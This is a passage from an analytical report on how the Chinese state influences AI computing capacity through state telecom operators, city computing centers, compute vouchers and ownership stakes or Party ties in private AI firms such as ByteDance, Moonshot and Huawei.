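All three operators also host other companies' equipment. This business is growing quickly at China Mobile, whose contracts for AI data centers exceeded 7 gigawatts by September 2026, China Daily reports. If cooling and other overheads took a third of that power and the rest ran Ascend chips like those at Huawei's Horinger site, the data centers would hold about 2.2 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 2,200 EFLOPS at FP16. That is about as much AI compute as China reported for the whole country in June 2026, so much of the contracted capacity is probably still under construction or waiting for chips.

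China Mobile needs far less power for its own AI business. At the Horinger site's ratio of computing to power, the computing equipment for the 112.7 EFLOPS it owns or rents would need about 240 megawatts. Even if its chips were half as efficient as Horinger's, hosting could become a much larger business than renting out chips.

The other operators report their size in ways that are hard to compare. China Telecom had nearly 8 gigawatts of total power capacity in mid-2026. Its *Announcement of Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* put its rack power at just over 3.2 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The company can't have more than doubled its data centers in half a year, so the newer figure probably includes cooling, reserves or sites still under construction. China Unicom counts 1.15 million standard cabinets of 2.5 kilowatts each, or about 2.9 gigawatts.

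#### The tenants

China Mobile does not seem to have published a list of its AI data center tenants. Analysts at Industrial Securities reported that China Unicom's data center customers include internet platforms and banks, and that the value of the company's AI data center contracts rose 60% in the first half of 2025. The tenants thus differ from the operators' cloud customers, who are mainly government bodies and state-owned enterprises.

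#### What a landlord can do to a tenant's chips

If a private platform keeps 10,000 of its chips in a China Mobile data center, China Mobile can estimate how busy they are from their power draw and traffic volume, but it can't read encrypted data or see which model is running. It can also cut the power, but it can't run its own jobs on the chips.

China Mobile could go further and seize the servers, since they are in its building. It would then have to erase them, install its own software and find engineers who know how to run the cluster. That would take weeks, and private companies would no longer trust its data centers with their servers.

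An operator has more influence over a tenant that wants to expand, because few halls can supply the electricity AI servers need. Over half of the power China Telecom recently added is for cabinets that use more than 100 kilowatts each, 40 times the official standard. An operator could give this scarce space to a state research project first, or offer it to a private company on condition that the company connects some chips to the operator's platform. The tenant can also rent from another operator or build its own data centers, as ByteDance and Alibaba have done. Hosting therefore gives the state some influence over where private companies expand, but very little over the jobs they run.

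### Do state-owned companies act on state orders?

In some ways the operators clearly behave differently from other telecom companies, which suggests that the state directs them as well as owns them. China Unicom writes that it fulfills "political, economic, and social responsibilities" and calls itself part of the industry's "national team". SASAC grades China Telecom's work on cloud technology and selects its AI projects for official lists. Both companies took part in a state-backed project on very large computing systems with Chinese chips, and the project won a top national science prize.

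Statements like these are partly a formality, since every central state company has to show that it serves national goals. Decisions that a purely commercial company would not have made are more useful evidence.

#### Investment and location

Computing made up 37% of China Unicom's capital spending in the first half of 2026. The company attributes the year's growth in computing investment to the "six networks" framework of April 2026, but its annual report for 2025 had already forecast a share above 35% for 2026. It therefore seems to have decided on the increase before the framework was announced. Demand for AI compute was rising fast enough to explain the decision without a government order.

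It is equally unclear whether state planning or commercial considerations determined where the data centers were built. In mid-2025, 85% of China Telecom's 580,000 cabinets were in the eight hubs, as the planners wanted. But the hubs include the regions around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, where a commercial operator would also have built.

#### Chips

Chip purchases are better evidence of state influence because the government wants Chinese chips, while many customers would rather keep using CUDA. MLex notes that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were keener on Nvidia's H20 than the operators were before the US restricted it in April 2025. The operators have probably lost some customers by turning to Huawei, as Guang Yang's remarks suggest.

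Still, some of these purchases would make commercial sense without political pressure. China Mobile announced the winners of its tender in 2025, months after Nvidia's H20 had become hard to get, and government customers often prefer Chinese equipment. Private companies have since come under similar pressure over Nvidia's H200. The operators' purchases therefore show that the state can influence what they buy, but it can also influence companies it doesn't own.

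#### Profits and dividends

Outside investors own almost a third of China Mobile and want profits and dividends. They can't outvote the state-owned parent company on ordinary matters, but Hong Kong's listing rules generally bar a parent from voting on its own large deals with its listed company. If the state were forcing the operators to build data centers at a loss, that loss should eventually appear in their accounts.

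A tax increase helped push down profits at all three operators in the first half of 2026. On January 1 the government raised the value-added tax on mobile data, text messages and broadband from 6% to 9%. An operator used to keep 94.3 yuan of a 100-yuan phone bill after this tax and now keeps 91.7. China Mobile and China Telecom both report that their profits would have grown without the change. Building data centers was not the main reason for the decline, since depreciation, which rises when a company buys expensive equipment, fell slightly at all three.

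If the state had wanted the operators to buy as many AI chips as possible, it could have accepted smaller dividends, but so far it has preferred to take much of the money. China Mobile paid its shareholders 47.5 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, three times what it invested in computing, and its total spending on equipment and other long-term assets fell. About 32.6 billion yuan of the dividends went to its parent company. China Telecom raised its payout from 72% to 75% of profit, although The Standard (2026) reported that the dividend itself fell by 11.4%.

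China Unicom paid no interim dividend in 2026, while its capital spending rose to 24.1 billion yuan from 20.2 billion a year earlier, according to The Standard's *China Unicom's H1 2026 profit falls 34.6pc as VAT rate rises* (2026). Repeating the previous year's interim dividend would have cost about 8.7 billion yuan, almost exactly what the company put into computing. This is the pattern one would expect if the state had begun to put computing ahead of dividends, but it may be a coincidence, since the company attributes its lower profit to the VAT increase and the timing of staff costs.

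#### Everyday jobs

None of this shows that officials choose which jobs the operators' chips run. There seems to be no published case of a ministry ordering an operator to drop a paying customer's job for another. If the reported use rates mean that customers or internal teams have reserved the chips, China Telecom has only about 4 EFLOPS of its own free at any time and China Mobile at most about 11, so a larger state job would displace existing work.

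A government order for computing capacity would be easier to carry out now than a few years ago. China Mobile has subsidiaries in all 31 provincial-level regions of the mainland, and in 2026 it set up an Office of Computing Power to plan and schedule their resources centrally. Its scheduling software now runs on its national, hub and regional platforms. China Telecom's Xirang platform works with more than 20 kinds of chip, and China Unicom can split training between regions and different types of GPU, although it doesn't report how much this slows training. The companies built these systems to sell computing more efficiently, but the systems would also let a minister get capacity quickly by calling one headquarters instead of 31 provincial offices.

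The operators' role may soon grow. Under the 2 trillion yuan plan that Bloomberg reported, they would run much of the new capacity and use mostly Chinese technology. Guang Yang expects this to bring them new revenue but also a heavy investment burden, and he suggests that hospitals, transport and smart-city projects fill the data centers first. Government-funded customers would make the investment safer for the operators. As buyers of computing power, officials could also influence what the chips are used for without giving the operators orders.

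## City governments' computing centers and compute vouchers

Chinese cities fund computing in two main ways. Some build their own AI computing centers, and many issue compute vouchers, local subsidies that pay part of a firm's bill for rented computing. A city usually owns the chips in a center it builds, but it has much less say over the chips that firms rent with vouchers, because they belong to someone else.

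### How a city builds a center

The Chengdu Intelligent Computing Center, which opened in 2022, is one of the largest AI computing facilities in southwest China. Two state-owned companies, Zhisuan Yunteng and Chengdu Zhisuan Cloud, set it up with Huawei for about $1.5 billion (roughly 11 billion yuan), according to *China’s AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), a report by the intelligence company Strider and the US policy group SCSP.

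Few cities can pay that much from their yearly budgets, so cities usually work through an investment company. The city gives the company land or starting capital, and the company borrows the rest from banks and bond investors. The city can also issue special bonds to fund a particular project, whose income is supposed to repay them. Caixin's *For China's Local Governments, AI Won't Replace Real Estate* (2026) describes local governments using special bonds and subsidies to build AI centers, which they hope will replace the depressed property sector. Zhang and Xu report that Jiujiang has already invested 1.085 billion yuan from its 2-billion-yuan investment fund, mainly in power and computing infrastructure.

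Rent alone may not repay the debt. At the price Jiuzhang charges small customers, one EFLOPS rented out continuously earns about 505 million yuan a year. To recover 11 billion yuan in five years, the Chengdu center would have to rent out about 4.4 EFLOPS continuously, before paying for electricity, staff or interest. Part of the money probably went into buildings, which last much longer than five years. The commentary in Caixin calls the expected cycle, in which investment produces growth and growth raises public revenue, a mirage.

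Strider and SCSP describe the Chengdu center's hardware as Chinese x86 processors and "DCU" accelerators. DCU is the Chinese chip designer Hygon's name for its products, but Huawei helped found the center and would be the obvious supplier. Either the center bought from both companies, or the description confuses it with another site, such as the city's supercomputing center. The software list includes fluid dynamics programs, which would fit a supercomputer. Other cities have chosen other suppliers. The first phase of a center in Taizhou, on the east coast, has 400 PFLOPS and runs on Cambricon's chips, according to an article by Zhang Wanli for the statistics bureau's newspaper.

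Strider and SCSP name the Chengdu center's founders but not the company that runs its machines. City bodies often share this work with a technology or telecom company. CAICT reports that Baidu builds and runs local centers. The Fujian government (2026) reports that a district technology bureau in Xiamen developed the Siming center with the local branch of China Mobile. Siming's capacity of more than 2,200 PFLOPS includes resources the center "integrated" as well as those it built, so the district and China Mobile may not own all of it.

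The Chengdu center is open to general AI work and also advertises to the armed forces. The advertised services include drone development, military databases and visual analysis for combat, though this doesn't prove that the military is a customer. Centers report mostly local companies and researchers as customers. Wuhan's center, which China Services Info's *Wuhan computing centers serve industries* (2023) calls public, has attracted more than 400 companies since 2021, and Dalian's has served 174 research teams and 55 companies, according to CAICT.

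City centers can be small. Wuhan's 400 PFLOPS equals about 400 H100s, if the city counts at FP16. CAICT writes that training a large general-purpose model takes a cluster of 10,000 chips or more, whereas a center with a few hundred PFLOPS can adapt models of around 10 billion parameters or run trained ones. A city that redirected such a center could therefore use it only for these smaller tasks.

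### The building wave and the idle centers

By June 2024, companies and governments in China had built or begun building more than 250 AI data centers, according to the government-backed consultancy CCID. Che cited this count that October in *China sees glut of AI data centres*. It includes centers from local governments, telecom operators and private investors, so not all of them are city-owned.

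Strider and SCSP made their own list of 207 Chinese-owned centers announced before March 2025, of which 106 were operating. Forty-four opened in 2024, compared with 15 in 2023. Of the 318 organizations that own, run or equip the centers, 77 are government bodies, mainly local governments and the agencies that oversee high-tech zones. Another 228 are companies, some of them state-owned, as in Chengdu, so counting only the 77 government bodies understates the local government role.

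The list is less reliable on capacity, because it includes all the planned capacity of projects built in several phases. According to an article by Yin Xisong, a center that the city of Huai'an, in Jiangsu province, developed with China Telecom has a first phase of 55 PFLOPS and a long-term plan for more than 4,000. Counting the plan would make the center over 70 times as large as its first phase.

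Some of the new centers had few customers. Helen Fang, an analyst at HSBC, told Che that government-backed companies had built data centers that now sat idle, often because they were far from the biggest cities or too small for mainstream demand. Shan Zhiguang of the State Information Center, a research body under the NDRC, had warned in April 2024 that many places were building centers to suit their suppliers' sales plans, before there was enough demand for large models. An employee of a chip start-up said provincial governments were keen to lift the local economy and gave little thought to how a center would operate once finished.

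Che also quotes a use rate of less than 5% for ordinary processors in privately held servers. That figure gives almost no evidence about whether city-owned centers have more AI chips than they need.

The choice of chips made the problem worse. Many government-backed projects had tacit orders to prefer Chinese hardware, according to Che. A former manager at the AI company SenseTime said that Chinese GPUs worked only with certain models. A company that wanted to use a foreign model therefore had to find Nvidia chips elsewhere, even if a nearby city center had spare capacity. Jixi, a coal-mining city in the far northeast, still agreed in May 2024 to a 14-billion-yuan data center that would use only Chinese suppliers.

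By late 2025, some local centers were underused, but CAICT described others that were busy. Ningbo's center had a use rate above 80%, and a center in Lichuan, a small mountain city in Hubei, was more than 80% full within three months of starting a new model service. CAICT picked these as good examples, so they are probably not typical.

"Full" can also refer to how much of a center customers occupy or how close its chips run to their theoretical speed. CAICT's industry survey found that a cluster is doing well if it reaches 40 to 50% of that speed while training a model. If customers occupy 80% of a center and their jobs run at 45% of theoretical speed, the center delivers 36% of its rated capacity.

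By November 2025, Wuxi's city computing platform had brought together 20 centers with 3,555 PFLOPS, but only 17 companies had used it, and sales totaled 23.99 million yuan. That would pay for about five days of the platform's full capacity at Jiuzhang's small-customer price. The centers can also sell directly to customers, so the platform's sales may greatly understate how much their chips were used.

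### Tighter money and stronger demand

The central government told cities to build computing centers somewhat ahead of demand, then began requiring national approval for large projects and discouraged new ones in areas with too many empty racks. CAICT now advises local officials to match each center to local industry and to avoid a rush of duplicate projects.

Cities are also finding it harder to borrow. In 2026 the stock exchanges, the interbank bond market and the NDRC all tightened the rules on bonds from city investment companies, according to 标普信评 (2026), the Chinese ratings arm of S&P. In April the State Council's general office called for higher-level review of government investment projects in key regions and sectors, to limit local debt. These measures apply to city investment in general, so cities have to divide the remaining borrowing among computing centers, roads and industrial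 parks.

Strained local finances strengthen the effect of the rules. In the first half of 2026, the gap between local governments' revenue and spending narrowed by less than 0.2% from a year earlier, and income from land sales fell faster. 标普信评 lists Guizhou, home to one of the eight hubs, among the provinces where overdue debts were concentrated, but doesn't link those debts to data centers.

Meanwhile, demand for computing has grown very quickly. Dowson Tong of Tencent told Yang in June 2026 that use of AI models had exploded but was still limited by the supply of computing power. Tencent's capital spending rose only 3% in 2025, to 79.2 billion yuan, because it could not buy enough GPUs. With supply this short, the operator of an idle cluster with suitable chips should be able to find a customer.

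Idle capacity is still a problem. In *智能算力服务研究报告* (April 2026), CAICT named the mismatch between supply and demand as a growing constraint on the industry, along with scattered, incompatible hardware and slow connections. Demand has probably filled most of the larger centers with good network links and usable software, but not the small clusters of older chips, since a company that needs 10,000 good chips gains little from 300 poor ones. Sinolytics reported in November 2025 that centers with government support must use only Chinese chips, which may also put off customers whose software runs on Nvidia's.

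### How a compute voucher works

Compute vouchers address the same problem by subsidizing customers. Shenzhen's "training voucher" is one of the more generous and works almost like a coupon.

Under the city's 2025 supplier rules, suppliers must be companies registered in Shenzhen or local branches of outside companies. Each needs a telecom license, at least 300 PFLOPS of computing power at FP16, and software that records how much computing each customer uses. There is no limit on the number of suppliers.

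A company, university or research institute then signs a contract with a listed supplier and submits it to the city's science and technology bureau. The October 2025 application rules require the customer to spend at least 500,000 yuan a year on renting AI compute to train or run models. If the bureau approves, the customer receives a voucher for up to half the contract's value, or 60% if the company is less than a year old.

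The customer gives the voucher to the supplier and pays the rest of the bill in cash. When the work is finished, the supplier claims the voucher's value from the city. The redemption guide for the first round of 2026 limits the city's payment to half of the final bill, or 60% for a start-up, and requires that the supplier and the customer have no ownership ties. It covers services completed since July 2024, so some suppliers may have waited more than a year and a half for the city's payment.

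In Beijing's Economic-Technological Development Area, known as E-Town, a company pays its whole computing bill and later applies to get 30% of it back. For computing used in the first half of 2026, it could apply from August 31 to September 20, according to the zone's *经开区2026年上半年“算力券”办事指南* (2026). The company submits the contract, tax invoices, bank records and a statement of actual use. One office checks that the file is complete and another examines its content. Outside experts then review the application, an auditor checks the accounts, and the zone publishes the names of successful applicants before paying them.

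#### The rules compared

Budgets and rates differ widely between cities. Lian reports that Hohhot sets aside 50 million yuan a year for compute vouchers from a 128 million yuan special fund for computing and AI. Hangzhou also announced 50 million yuan, for small and medium-sized companies, in 2023, according to Strider and SCSP. Zhuhai's draft measures of March 2025 proposed up to 500 million yuan. The table also draws on Beijing's 2026 application rules, an article on Qingdao by Wang Mingming and a 2026 policy from the Quanzhou government (泉州市政府).

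| Place | Budget | Share of the bill | Yearly cap per user | Eligible users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing E-Town | 100 million yuan a year | 30% | 20 million yuan | Companies and other organizations operating in the zone |
| Beijing, citywide | Not stated | 10 to 50% | 0.3 to 30 million yuan | Research institutes and companies in chosen fields |
| Shenzhen | Set each year | 50%; 60% for new firms | 10 million yuan | Companies, universities and institutes spending at least 500,000 yuan |
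| Zhuhai (draft) | Up to 500 million yuan | 50%; 60% for firms with registered AI services | 10 million yuan | Companies buying through the city's platform |
| Qingdao | Set each year | 20% | 1 million yuan; 5 million for developers of large models | Companies |
| Quanzhou | Not stated | 30% | 100,000 yuan | Companies with AI cloud bills above 50,000 yuan |

Take a company that rents 64 chips of 312 teraFLOPS each from January through June 2026. At Jiuzhang's price of 18 yuan an hour, 64 chips cost 1,152 yuan an hour. The half-year has 4,344 hours, so the bill comes to about 5 million yuan. If the company meets the conditions and receives the highest rate, it pays:

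| Where the company applies | Voucher | Company's own cost |
|---|---|---|
| No voucher | 0 | 5.0 million yuan |
| Quanzhou | 0.1 million yuan | 4.9 million yuan |
| Qingdao | 1.0 million yuan | 4.0 million yuan |
| Beijing E-Town | 1.5 million yuan | 3.5 million yuan |
| Shenzhen | 2.5 million yuan | 2.5 million yuan |
| Shenzhen, firm under a year old | 3.0 million yuan | 2.0 million yuan |

The Beijing E-Town figure assumes that the whole bill is for GPUs, because the zone doesn't subsidize storage or networking.

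A compute voucher can determine whether a start-up trains a model at all, but it would make little difference to a large developer. On a bill of 100 million yuan, the cap would limit Beijing E-Town's contribution to 20% and Shenzhen's to 10%.

#### How much capacity the vouchers could pay for

Hohhot's 50 million yuan voucher budget is enough to rent about 0.1 EFLOPS for a year at Jiuzhang's small-customer price, or less than 0.1% of the city's 120 EFLOPS of AI compute. But a voucher pays only part of the bill. If Hohhot covers 20%, as Qingdao does, its budget supports 250 million yuan of rentals, or about 0.5 EFLOPS, which is 0.4% of the city's capacity.

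Bulk prices would raise the share. At China Mobile's average revenue of roughly 104 million yuan a year per EFLOPS, Hohhot's vouchers could support 2.4 EFLOPS of rentals, or 2% of the city's capacity. That percentage will fall if the city comes anywhere near its expansion goal for the end of 2026.

The share could be larger in Beijing. CAICT reports that the city had over 33 EFLOPS of AI compute after its 2024 expansion. At a subsidy of 30%, E-Town's 100 million yuan would support 2% of that compute at Jiuzhang's price, or 10% at China Mobile's average revenue. Beijing has surely added capacity since then, so the true share is lower, though the citywide vouchers would raise it somewhat.

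### Do vouchers direct compute?

Voucher rules can favor certain suppliers. Under Zhuhai's draft, vouchers would pay only for computing bought through the city's own platform. Shenzhen's threshold of 300 PFLOPS excludes the smallest suppliers but is easy for Alibaba or China Telecom to meet. Under a new program in Jiangxi province, suppliers are asked to be able to provide services locally.

Some rules also influence the choice of chips. Beijing's rules deny support for hardware that national authorities have called a security risk or advised against using. They don't name any company, but the city could stop paying for a particular Nvidia chip as soon as a ministry objected to it. Shanghai seems less restrictive. The sample forms in its 2026 application notice include Nvidia's A100, A800 and H100 as well as Huawei's Ascend 910B, so officials evidently expected claims for both companies'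 chips.

Cities target their support most openly by industry. In Beijing, certain research institutes working on robotics, AI agents, scientific AI or models that simulate the physical world can recover up to half of their costs, capped at 30 million yuan. A company whose only qualification is a newly registered model can recover at most 10%, capped at 300,000 yuan. Shanghai's favored fields range from self-driving cars to education and advertising, so its list probably excludes few applicants.

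A customer using a compute voucher decides which model to train and signs the contract, and the city pays afterwards. Officials who disapprove can refuse the subsidy, but they can't put another job on the chips. Capacity rented with a voucher therefore stays in the same category as before. China Telecom's chips are still state-owned, and Alibaba's are still private.

Vouchers may be more useful to officials as a source of information. On Shanghai's form, companies must list every training task, with its name, the model's size, the amount of data, the type and number of chips, and start and end times to the second. They must also bring the original log files to the review so that officials can spot-check them. One sample entry describes a model trained for 51 days on 72 A800s. A government platform that only monitors capacity might show that a cluster is busy, but not which company is training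 which model on it.

#### Take-up and abuse

The voucher rules give budgets but not the amounts cities have paid out, so it is hard to tell how popular the programs are. In some cities, sales on the city's platform give a rough upper limit on payouts. Wang writes that Qingdao's platform has matched buyers and sellers for more than 130 million yuan of computing in total. If all of those trades had earned the full 20% subsidy, the city would have paid out about 26 million yuan. By comparison, Qingdao's data centers earned over 2.1 billion yuan in 2025 alone.

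In 2024, 深圳市科技创新局, Shenzhen's science and technology bureau, capped voucher support at 3 million yuan a year, or 2 million for larger companies. Later rules raised the cap to 10 million for everyone, which suggests that the first voucher was too small for the companies the city wanted to help. Jiangxi's *江西省算力券（数据券）管理办法* (2026), in force since August 6, covers up to 20% of the bill, with a limit of 1 million yuan per user, but the province will cut the rate if approved claims exceed the budget.

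Some of the rules are meant to prevent abuse. Beijing bars any shared ownership, directors or profits between a compute provider and its customer, and requires prices in line with the market, because two firms with the same owner could otherwise rent chips to each other at an inflated price and collect the subsidy. A company could also claim twice for one bill, so Beijing limits combined support from all levels of government to 50% of the cost. Jiangxi can recover money from applicants who invent results, and can bar them from applying again.

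Idle rentals are harder to detect, since the contract and the payment are both real. Shanghai's form compares the chip-days a company rented with those it used. In the sample, a company rents 128 chips for 90 days, or 11,520 chip-days, and uses 10,190 of them, or 88%. The city uses this record to calculate the subsidy, so a company that leaves rented chips idle may receive less.

Beijing E-Town added its outside auditor recently. Its guide for the March round required an expert review but no outside audit (北京经开区, 2026). The zone may have found false claims or wanted more protection for a program that can pay one company 20 million yuan.

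Vouchers can waste money even if every applicant is honest. When a city subsidizes rentals at a center it owns, the voucher money becomes income for the city's own company. The center looks busier and more profitable than it would at market prices, which could help officials argue for building another.

### A national effort or a contest between cities?

Strider and SCSP describe China's AI construction as a state-directed campaign, and the evidence of central coordination is clear. Shanghai's call for computing partners cites both the 2023 national plan for the computing network and a 2026 MIIT notice on affordable computing for small firms. Voucher rules in distant places also share many details, such as the ban on related parties and payment only after use. Xiamen's Siming center, which began as a district project, is now part of the national network.

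Strider and SCSP also point out that the centers they found have over 750 EFLOPS of existing and planned capacity, far above the central government's 2025 target of 105 EFLOPS for AI. The comparison can't show whether cities built more than Beijing wanted, because the two figures may be at different precisions. If the target is at FP32, as the report suggests, it is equivalent to 210 EFLOPS at FP16 by the report's own conversion, or nearly 1,600 at the H100's FP16-to-FP32 ratio of about 15 to 1.

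Local governments appear to use their freedom to compete with one another. Hohhot aims to become the "world's computing valley", and Chongqing has set a large target for 2027. Sinolytics cites reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offered electricity subsidies of up to 50% to large facilities with Chinese chips. Most of the voucher programs require users to register or operate locally, which helps a city attract companies from its neighbors but doesn't put the country's idle chips to better use.

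Competition among cities explains the glut better than central planning does. A central planner trying to make the most of scarce chips would have had little reason to spread them over many small centers, some far from customers. That pattern makes more sense if local leaders each want their own center, especially when property no longer brings in money. Central policy still matters, because it made computing a respectable way for cities to spend money and pushed them toward Chinese chips.

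Jiangxi province runs a single voucher program through its own scheduling platform and also encourages its cities to write their own voucher policies. Under this arrangement, a ministry that wanted to use city-owned chips would have to negotiate with dozens of city governments, each with debts to repay and local companies waiting for the same machines.

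## Party and state influence over private AI firms

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent decide what runs on their chips, so the state has to influence the people who run these companies if it wants to change those decisions. It can buy small stakes, set up Party organizations, withhold licenses or give instructions. Officials created most of these channels to control media content, data and foreign technology, and only some of the channels apply to computing capacity.

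### Golden shares

A golden share is a small state shareholding, often 1%, that carries special rights such as a board seat or a veto. The practice comes from the media industry. In 2016 China's media regulator advised state groups that took such shares to demand at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content, according to the NZ Herald. Sayari (2026), a company that sells corporate data, thinks the original aim was to let media companies grow with private and foreign money while the state kept some influence over them.

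ByteDance is the best-documented case. On April 30, 2021, its unit Beijing ByteDance Technology sold 1% of its shares to a company owned by the national broadcaster, the Beijing city government's investment arm, and a fund under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The new shareholder could appoint one of the unit's three directors and chose Wu Shugang, according to BusinessLIVE's *Beijing tightens grip with 1% stake and seat on board* (2021).

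KrASIA's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance* reported that the state investor paid only 2 million yuan. That price values the whole unit at 200 million yuan, a tiny sum for a company that runs the video app Douyin and the news app Toutiao, so the state was evidently paying for the board seat. The CAC's fund had already invested in many start-ups, including the AI company SenseTime, but BNN Bloomberg (2021) called it highly unusual for the government to directly appoint a board member of a private technology firm.

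The state took golden shares in Alibaba's entertainment and culture arm, which earned about 4% of the group's revenue, according to Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown*. Asia Fund Managers reports that China Mobile is one of the backers of the fund that bought into an Alibaba unit. According to NZ Herald, one person close to Tencent said the company was pushing for a government investor from its home city, Shenzhen, instead of the Beijing fund that had bought into its rivals. Sayari now counts Tencent among the three large platforms with golden shares.

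A 1% stake carries a veto over a platform's strategic decisions only if the company's charter grants one, although Sayari argues that the stake is enough. One director out of three can ask questions and read board papers, but the other two can outvote him if he has no veto.

The state's golden shares are in particular subsidiaries, and the chips may belong to other subsidiaries. Alibaba's is in its entertainment arm, which is separate from its cloud business. At Datong, Volcano Cloud (Datong) applied for a data center's power connection, not the ByteDance unit with the state director. Counting all the chips of any group with a golden share in any subsidiary would include nearly everything the three platforms own, while counting only the chips that belong to the subsidiary with the golden share might yield almost nothing.

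### Party organizations

The Communist Party's constitution calls for a Party organization in every workplace with at least three Party members, and China's Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for its activities. In a state-owned company such as China Mobile, the Party committee discusses major decisions before the board makes them. A private firm's Party committee has a weaker formal role. It promotes Party policy, monitors whether the firm obeys the law, and leads the trade union.

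In April 2018, regulators ordered ByteDance to close Neihan Duanzi, a popular app for jokes and short videos. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, quickly apologized publicly and promised to strengthen Party work inside the company and hire thousands more content reviewers. Because the order came from regulators, the case doesn't show that the company's Party committee had any power of its own.

Few of the people who run Chinese AI companies are publicly known to be Party members. *Built and Owned* (2026), a report by WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese businesses, uses a February 2025 list of 52 leading figures in Chinese AI. The list marks seven as members, including officials, laboratory directors and only one chief executive. The true number may be higher, because membership is often private. For example, it was not widely known that Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, was a member until People's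 Daily mentioned it in 2018.

A Party committee could pass on a request for computing capacity or tell officials that a company has idle chips. There seems to be no published case of such a committee deciding which jobs a private firm's chips run.

### State money in the AI start-ups

State funds often invest in start-ups through partnerships, which makes their stakes hard to see. WireScreen traced the owners of five leading model developers as of August 6, 2026, mostly through the filings of their Chinese operating companies.

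| Company | Founders' position | Stake traced to government bodies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng holds 81.6% | 0.28% |
| Moonshot AI | Yang Zhilin holds 51.8% | 18.1% |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie controls the votes with 22.7% of the shares | No figure |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Eight shareholders acting together hold 30.2% | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University |
| StepFun | Unclear since a restructuring in April 2026 | State investors joined in January 2026; no figure |

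Founders clearly control the first three, though the state indirectly owns part of Moonshot. Moonshot's share register lists 13 direct shareholders, including Yang, Tencent and several investment partnerships, and none of them is a government body. Behind the partnerships, however, WireScreen found 18 government bodies with a combined 18.1%. The national pension fund has the largest stake, at 7.4%, followed by Shenzhen's finance bureau with 2.7%, the central SASAC with 1.3% and the city government of Yangzhou with 1%. The smallest stake is 0.1%.

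#### Why shares, votes and control differ

A share normally gives its owner a vote and part of the company's profits, but a company can give some shares more votes than others. MiniMax did this before it listed in Hong Kong, where the stock exchange lets founders hold shares with up to ten votes each. If the 22.7% of shares owned by its founder, Yan, carried ten votes each and all other shares carried one, he would have about 75% of the votes. He actually had 72.1% at listing.

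Under the reported terms of DeepSeek's June 2026 funding round, commercial investors took units without voting rights and agreed not to sell for five years. A national AI fund holds the state's 0.28%, reportedly the only outside stake with voting rights. Asia Society's description of DeepSeek as partially state-owned is therefore correct, but Liang can outvote the fund on everything. Regardless of the size of its stake, the fund may learn things that other investors don't, and Liang may want to keep it happy.

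Moonshot's government investors hold their stakes through investment partnerships, in which a manager usually decides how to vote the shares and the investors who supplied the money have little say. Yangzhou's government probably can't tell the fund's manager what to do, let alone Yang. Even if all 18 government bodies could act together, they would have 18.1% of the votes, compared with Yang's 51.8%.

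WireScreen separately records stakes of 4.5% for state enterprises, 3.6% for government guidance funds and 1.8% for state-linked insurers. It warns against adding the first two to the total, but even adding everything would give 28%, less than the third of the votes needed to block a change to the company's charter.

The state would also gain little hardware by controlling a start-up, because start-ups own far less than the platforms do. The platforms may give the state more influence over start-ups than the government funds do. Tencent has invested in all five start-ups and Alibaba in three, and both rent out computing power. If officials influence Tencent's decisions about whom to supply, they can affect even start-ups in which the state has no stake.

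### Licenses, travel limits and legal duties

Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and pass a security assessment. The rules don't apply to models that a company only develops or uses internally. The CAC can therefore delay a chatbot's release and leave the chips meant to run it idle, but the company can still train the model before approval and use it internally.

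MERICS reports that the regulator, the CAC, also partly relaxed its planned requirements in the summer of 2023, probably to help Chinese developers compete with American ones. In July 2023, the government chose Baidu, Huawei, Alibaba, China Mobile and two other companies to develop national standards for large models under the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Beijing's city government went further and expected capable firms to share their computing power under a partnership plan for advanced AI. MERICS doubted that competitors would do so, and Tencent's recent complaints about its own shortage suggest it was right.

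Regulators have more influence when a company wants to sell shares to the public. WireScreen reports that StepFun dismantled its foreign holding company in April 2026 under regulatory pressure on such structures, and that Moonshot may do the same. This brings more of the ownership under Chinese law but does not move the chips.

Officials can also limit where staff travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had handed over their passports. Such limits mainly protect technical knowledge, but they can also affect access to computing. The Journal also reported in 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on rented Nvidia chips. Employees without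 passports can't make such trips, though they can still log in to foreign data centers from China.

Several laws require companies to cooperate with the state. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support intelligence work, and the Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to provide data that the police and security services lawfully request. An agency could use these powers to read what is on a server or to get help from the engineers who run it. Neither law sets out a procedure for taking over a cluster and giving it other work. The mobilization law does allow governments to requisition equipment, but only in an emergency.

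### Huawei as a hard case

Huawei has no known government shareholder, but many people outside China regard it as an arm of the state. Its ownership is unusual enough to be interpreted in more than one way.

Huawei's operating company belongs to a holding company. The founder, Ren Zhengfei, owns about 1% of the holding company, and a trade union committee owns the rest. Huawei describes the committee as a legal vehicle for its employees, who receive "virtual shares" and elect the representatives who choose the board. Ren can veto some decisions.

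Christopher Balding and Donald Clarke challenged this account in a 2019 paper, *Who Owns Huawei?* They pointed out that virtual shares are a contractual right to part of the profits, not ownership of the company. Chinese trade unions answer to a national federation under the Party's leadership. Balding and Clarke argued that if Huawei's union committee works like other Chinese unions, the company may effectively be state-owned. Huawei replied that the union doesn't run the business.

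The paper argues convincingly that employees do not own Huawei, but its case for state ownership depends on the union's ownership being more than formal. The union might hold title to the shares and still have no say in who runs the company. The Party's personnel department openly chooses the heads of China Mobile, but there is no similar record of officials replacing Huawei's leaders.

Huawei develops AI chips and works with Peng Cheng Laboratory, as the government wants, but it would have good commercial reasons to do both without orders. US sanctions have cut it off from foreign suppliers, and Beijing's campaign against Nvidia brings it customers. Its behavior therefore doesn't show how much the state influences it. A decision that cost Huawei a lot of money and helped only the state would be better evidence.

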